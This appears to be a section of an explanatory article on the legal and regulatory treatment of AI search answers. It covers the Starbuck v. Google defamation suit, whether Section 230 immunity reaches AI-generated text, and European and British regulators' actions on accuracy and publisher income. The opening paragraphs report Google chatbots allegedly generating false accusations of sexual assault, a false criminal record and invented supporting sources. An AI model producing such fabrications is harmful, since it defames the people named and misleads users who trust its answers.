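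The activist Robby Starbuck's suit concerns Google's chatbots and related models rather than AI Overviews. He alleges that they generated false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record, along with made-up sources to support them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

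That decision means only that the case can continue. At this stage, Delaware judges must accept a complaint's factual allegations and decide whether the claims could succeed, not how likely that is. Starbuck alleges that false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google replied that Starbuck cannot call the system unreliable and also rely on its figure.

### Whether platform immunity covers AI answers

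The largest open question for American courts in this area is whether Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act covers AI search answers. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Under it, a service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

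An overview can relate to its sources in different ways, and the argument for immunity gets weaker as Google's system adds more:

- **Quotation.** If an overview copies a false sentence from a website and names the site, Google can argue that the site provided the information.
- **Paraphrase.** If the overview rewords the sentence or combines it with others, Google has at least helped to develop the text. A court would have to decide whether that help contributed to what made the statement harmful.
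- **Invention.** If no source contains the accusation, it is hard to see who the other provider could be.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares AI Overviews with social media. Early platforms showed other people's posts in chronological order and behaved much like carriers, while later ones chose what each user saw and so acted more like publishers. The essay treats AI Overviews as a less ambiguous case than either. In a nonbinding remark at a February 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that the law might not protect AI-generated content.

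The Starbuck decision does not resolve the question, because Google did not rely on immunity in its motion to dismiss. Google also accepted, for that motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. Adams noted this and took no position on the wider issue.

### What European and British regulators have asked

Regulators have done much more about competition and publishers' income than about accuracy. On accuracy, the European Commission has mainly asked for information. The Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce serious risks from their services. In March 2024, the Commission used the act to ask Google, Microsoft and others how they were dealing with risks from generative AI, including hallucinations. Two months later, it ordered Microsoft to provide more information about Bing's AI features. Neither request set a maximum error rate or required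 a service to cite its sources correctly.

The Munich I Regional Court found that the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act provide only for complaints to a supervisory authority, so it decided the publishers' case under ordinary German civil law.

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom has said that AI tools which search several websites can count as search services under the Online Safety Act. The Act concerns illegal content and material harmful to children, so it would not cover an AI overview that gives the wrong opening date for a museum.

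Independent publishers complained to the European Commission about Google's AI Overviews in June 2025, and the Commission opened a formal competition investigation in December. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' work in its AI answers without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in ordinary search. Both concerns could apply even if the overviews were accurate.

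Publishers have some evidence of lost traffic. AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, according to a study cited by Xu and colleagues. They also cite a survey of large publishers that found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The survey does not show how much of that fall AI Overviews caused. In Xu and colleagues' own sample, at least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income.

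In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose conduct rules on the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026, the authority proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews and that Google should attribute the content it does use. It also proposed rules on fair ranking.

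The attribution proposal comes closest to addressing unsupported claims, although its main purpose is to give publishers credit. The opt-out could inadvertently make overviews less accurate. If many careful publishers withdraw their pages, overviews may have to draw on weaker pages, and some questions that are well covered today could become data voids for AI search.
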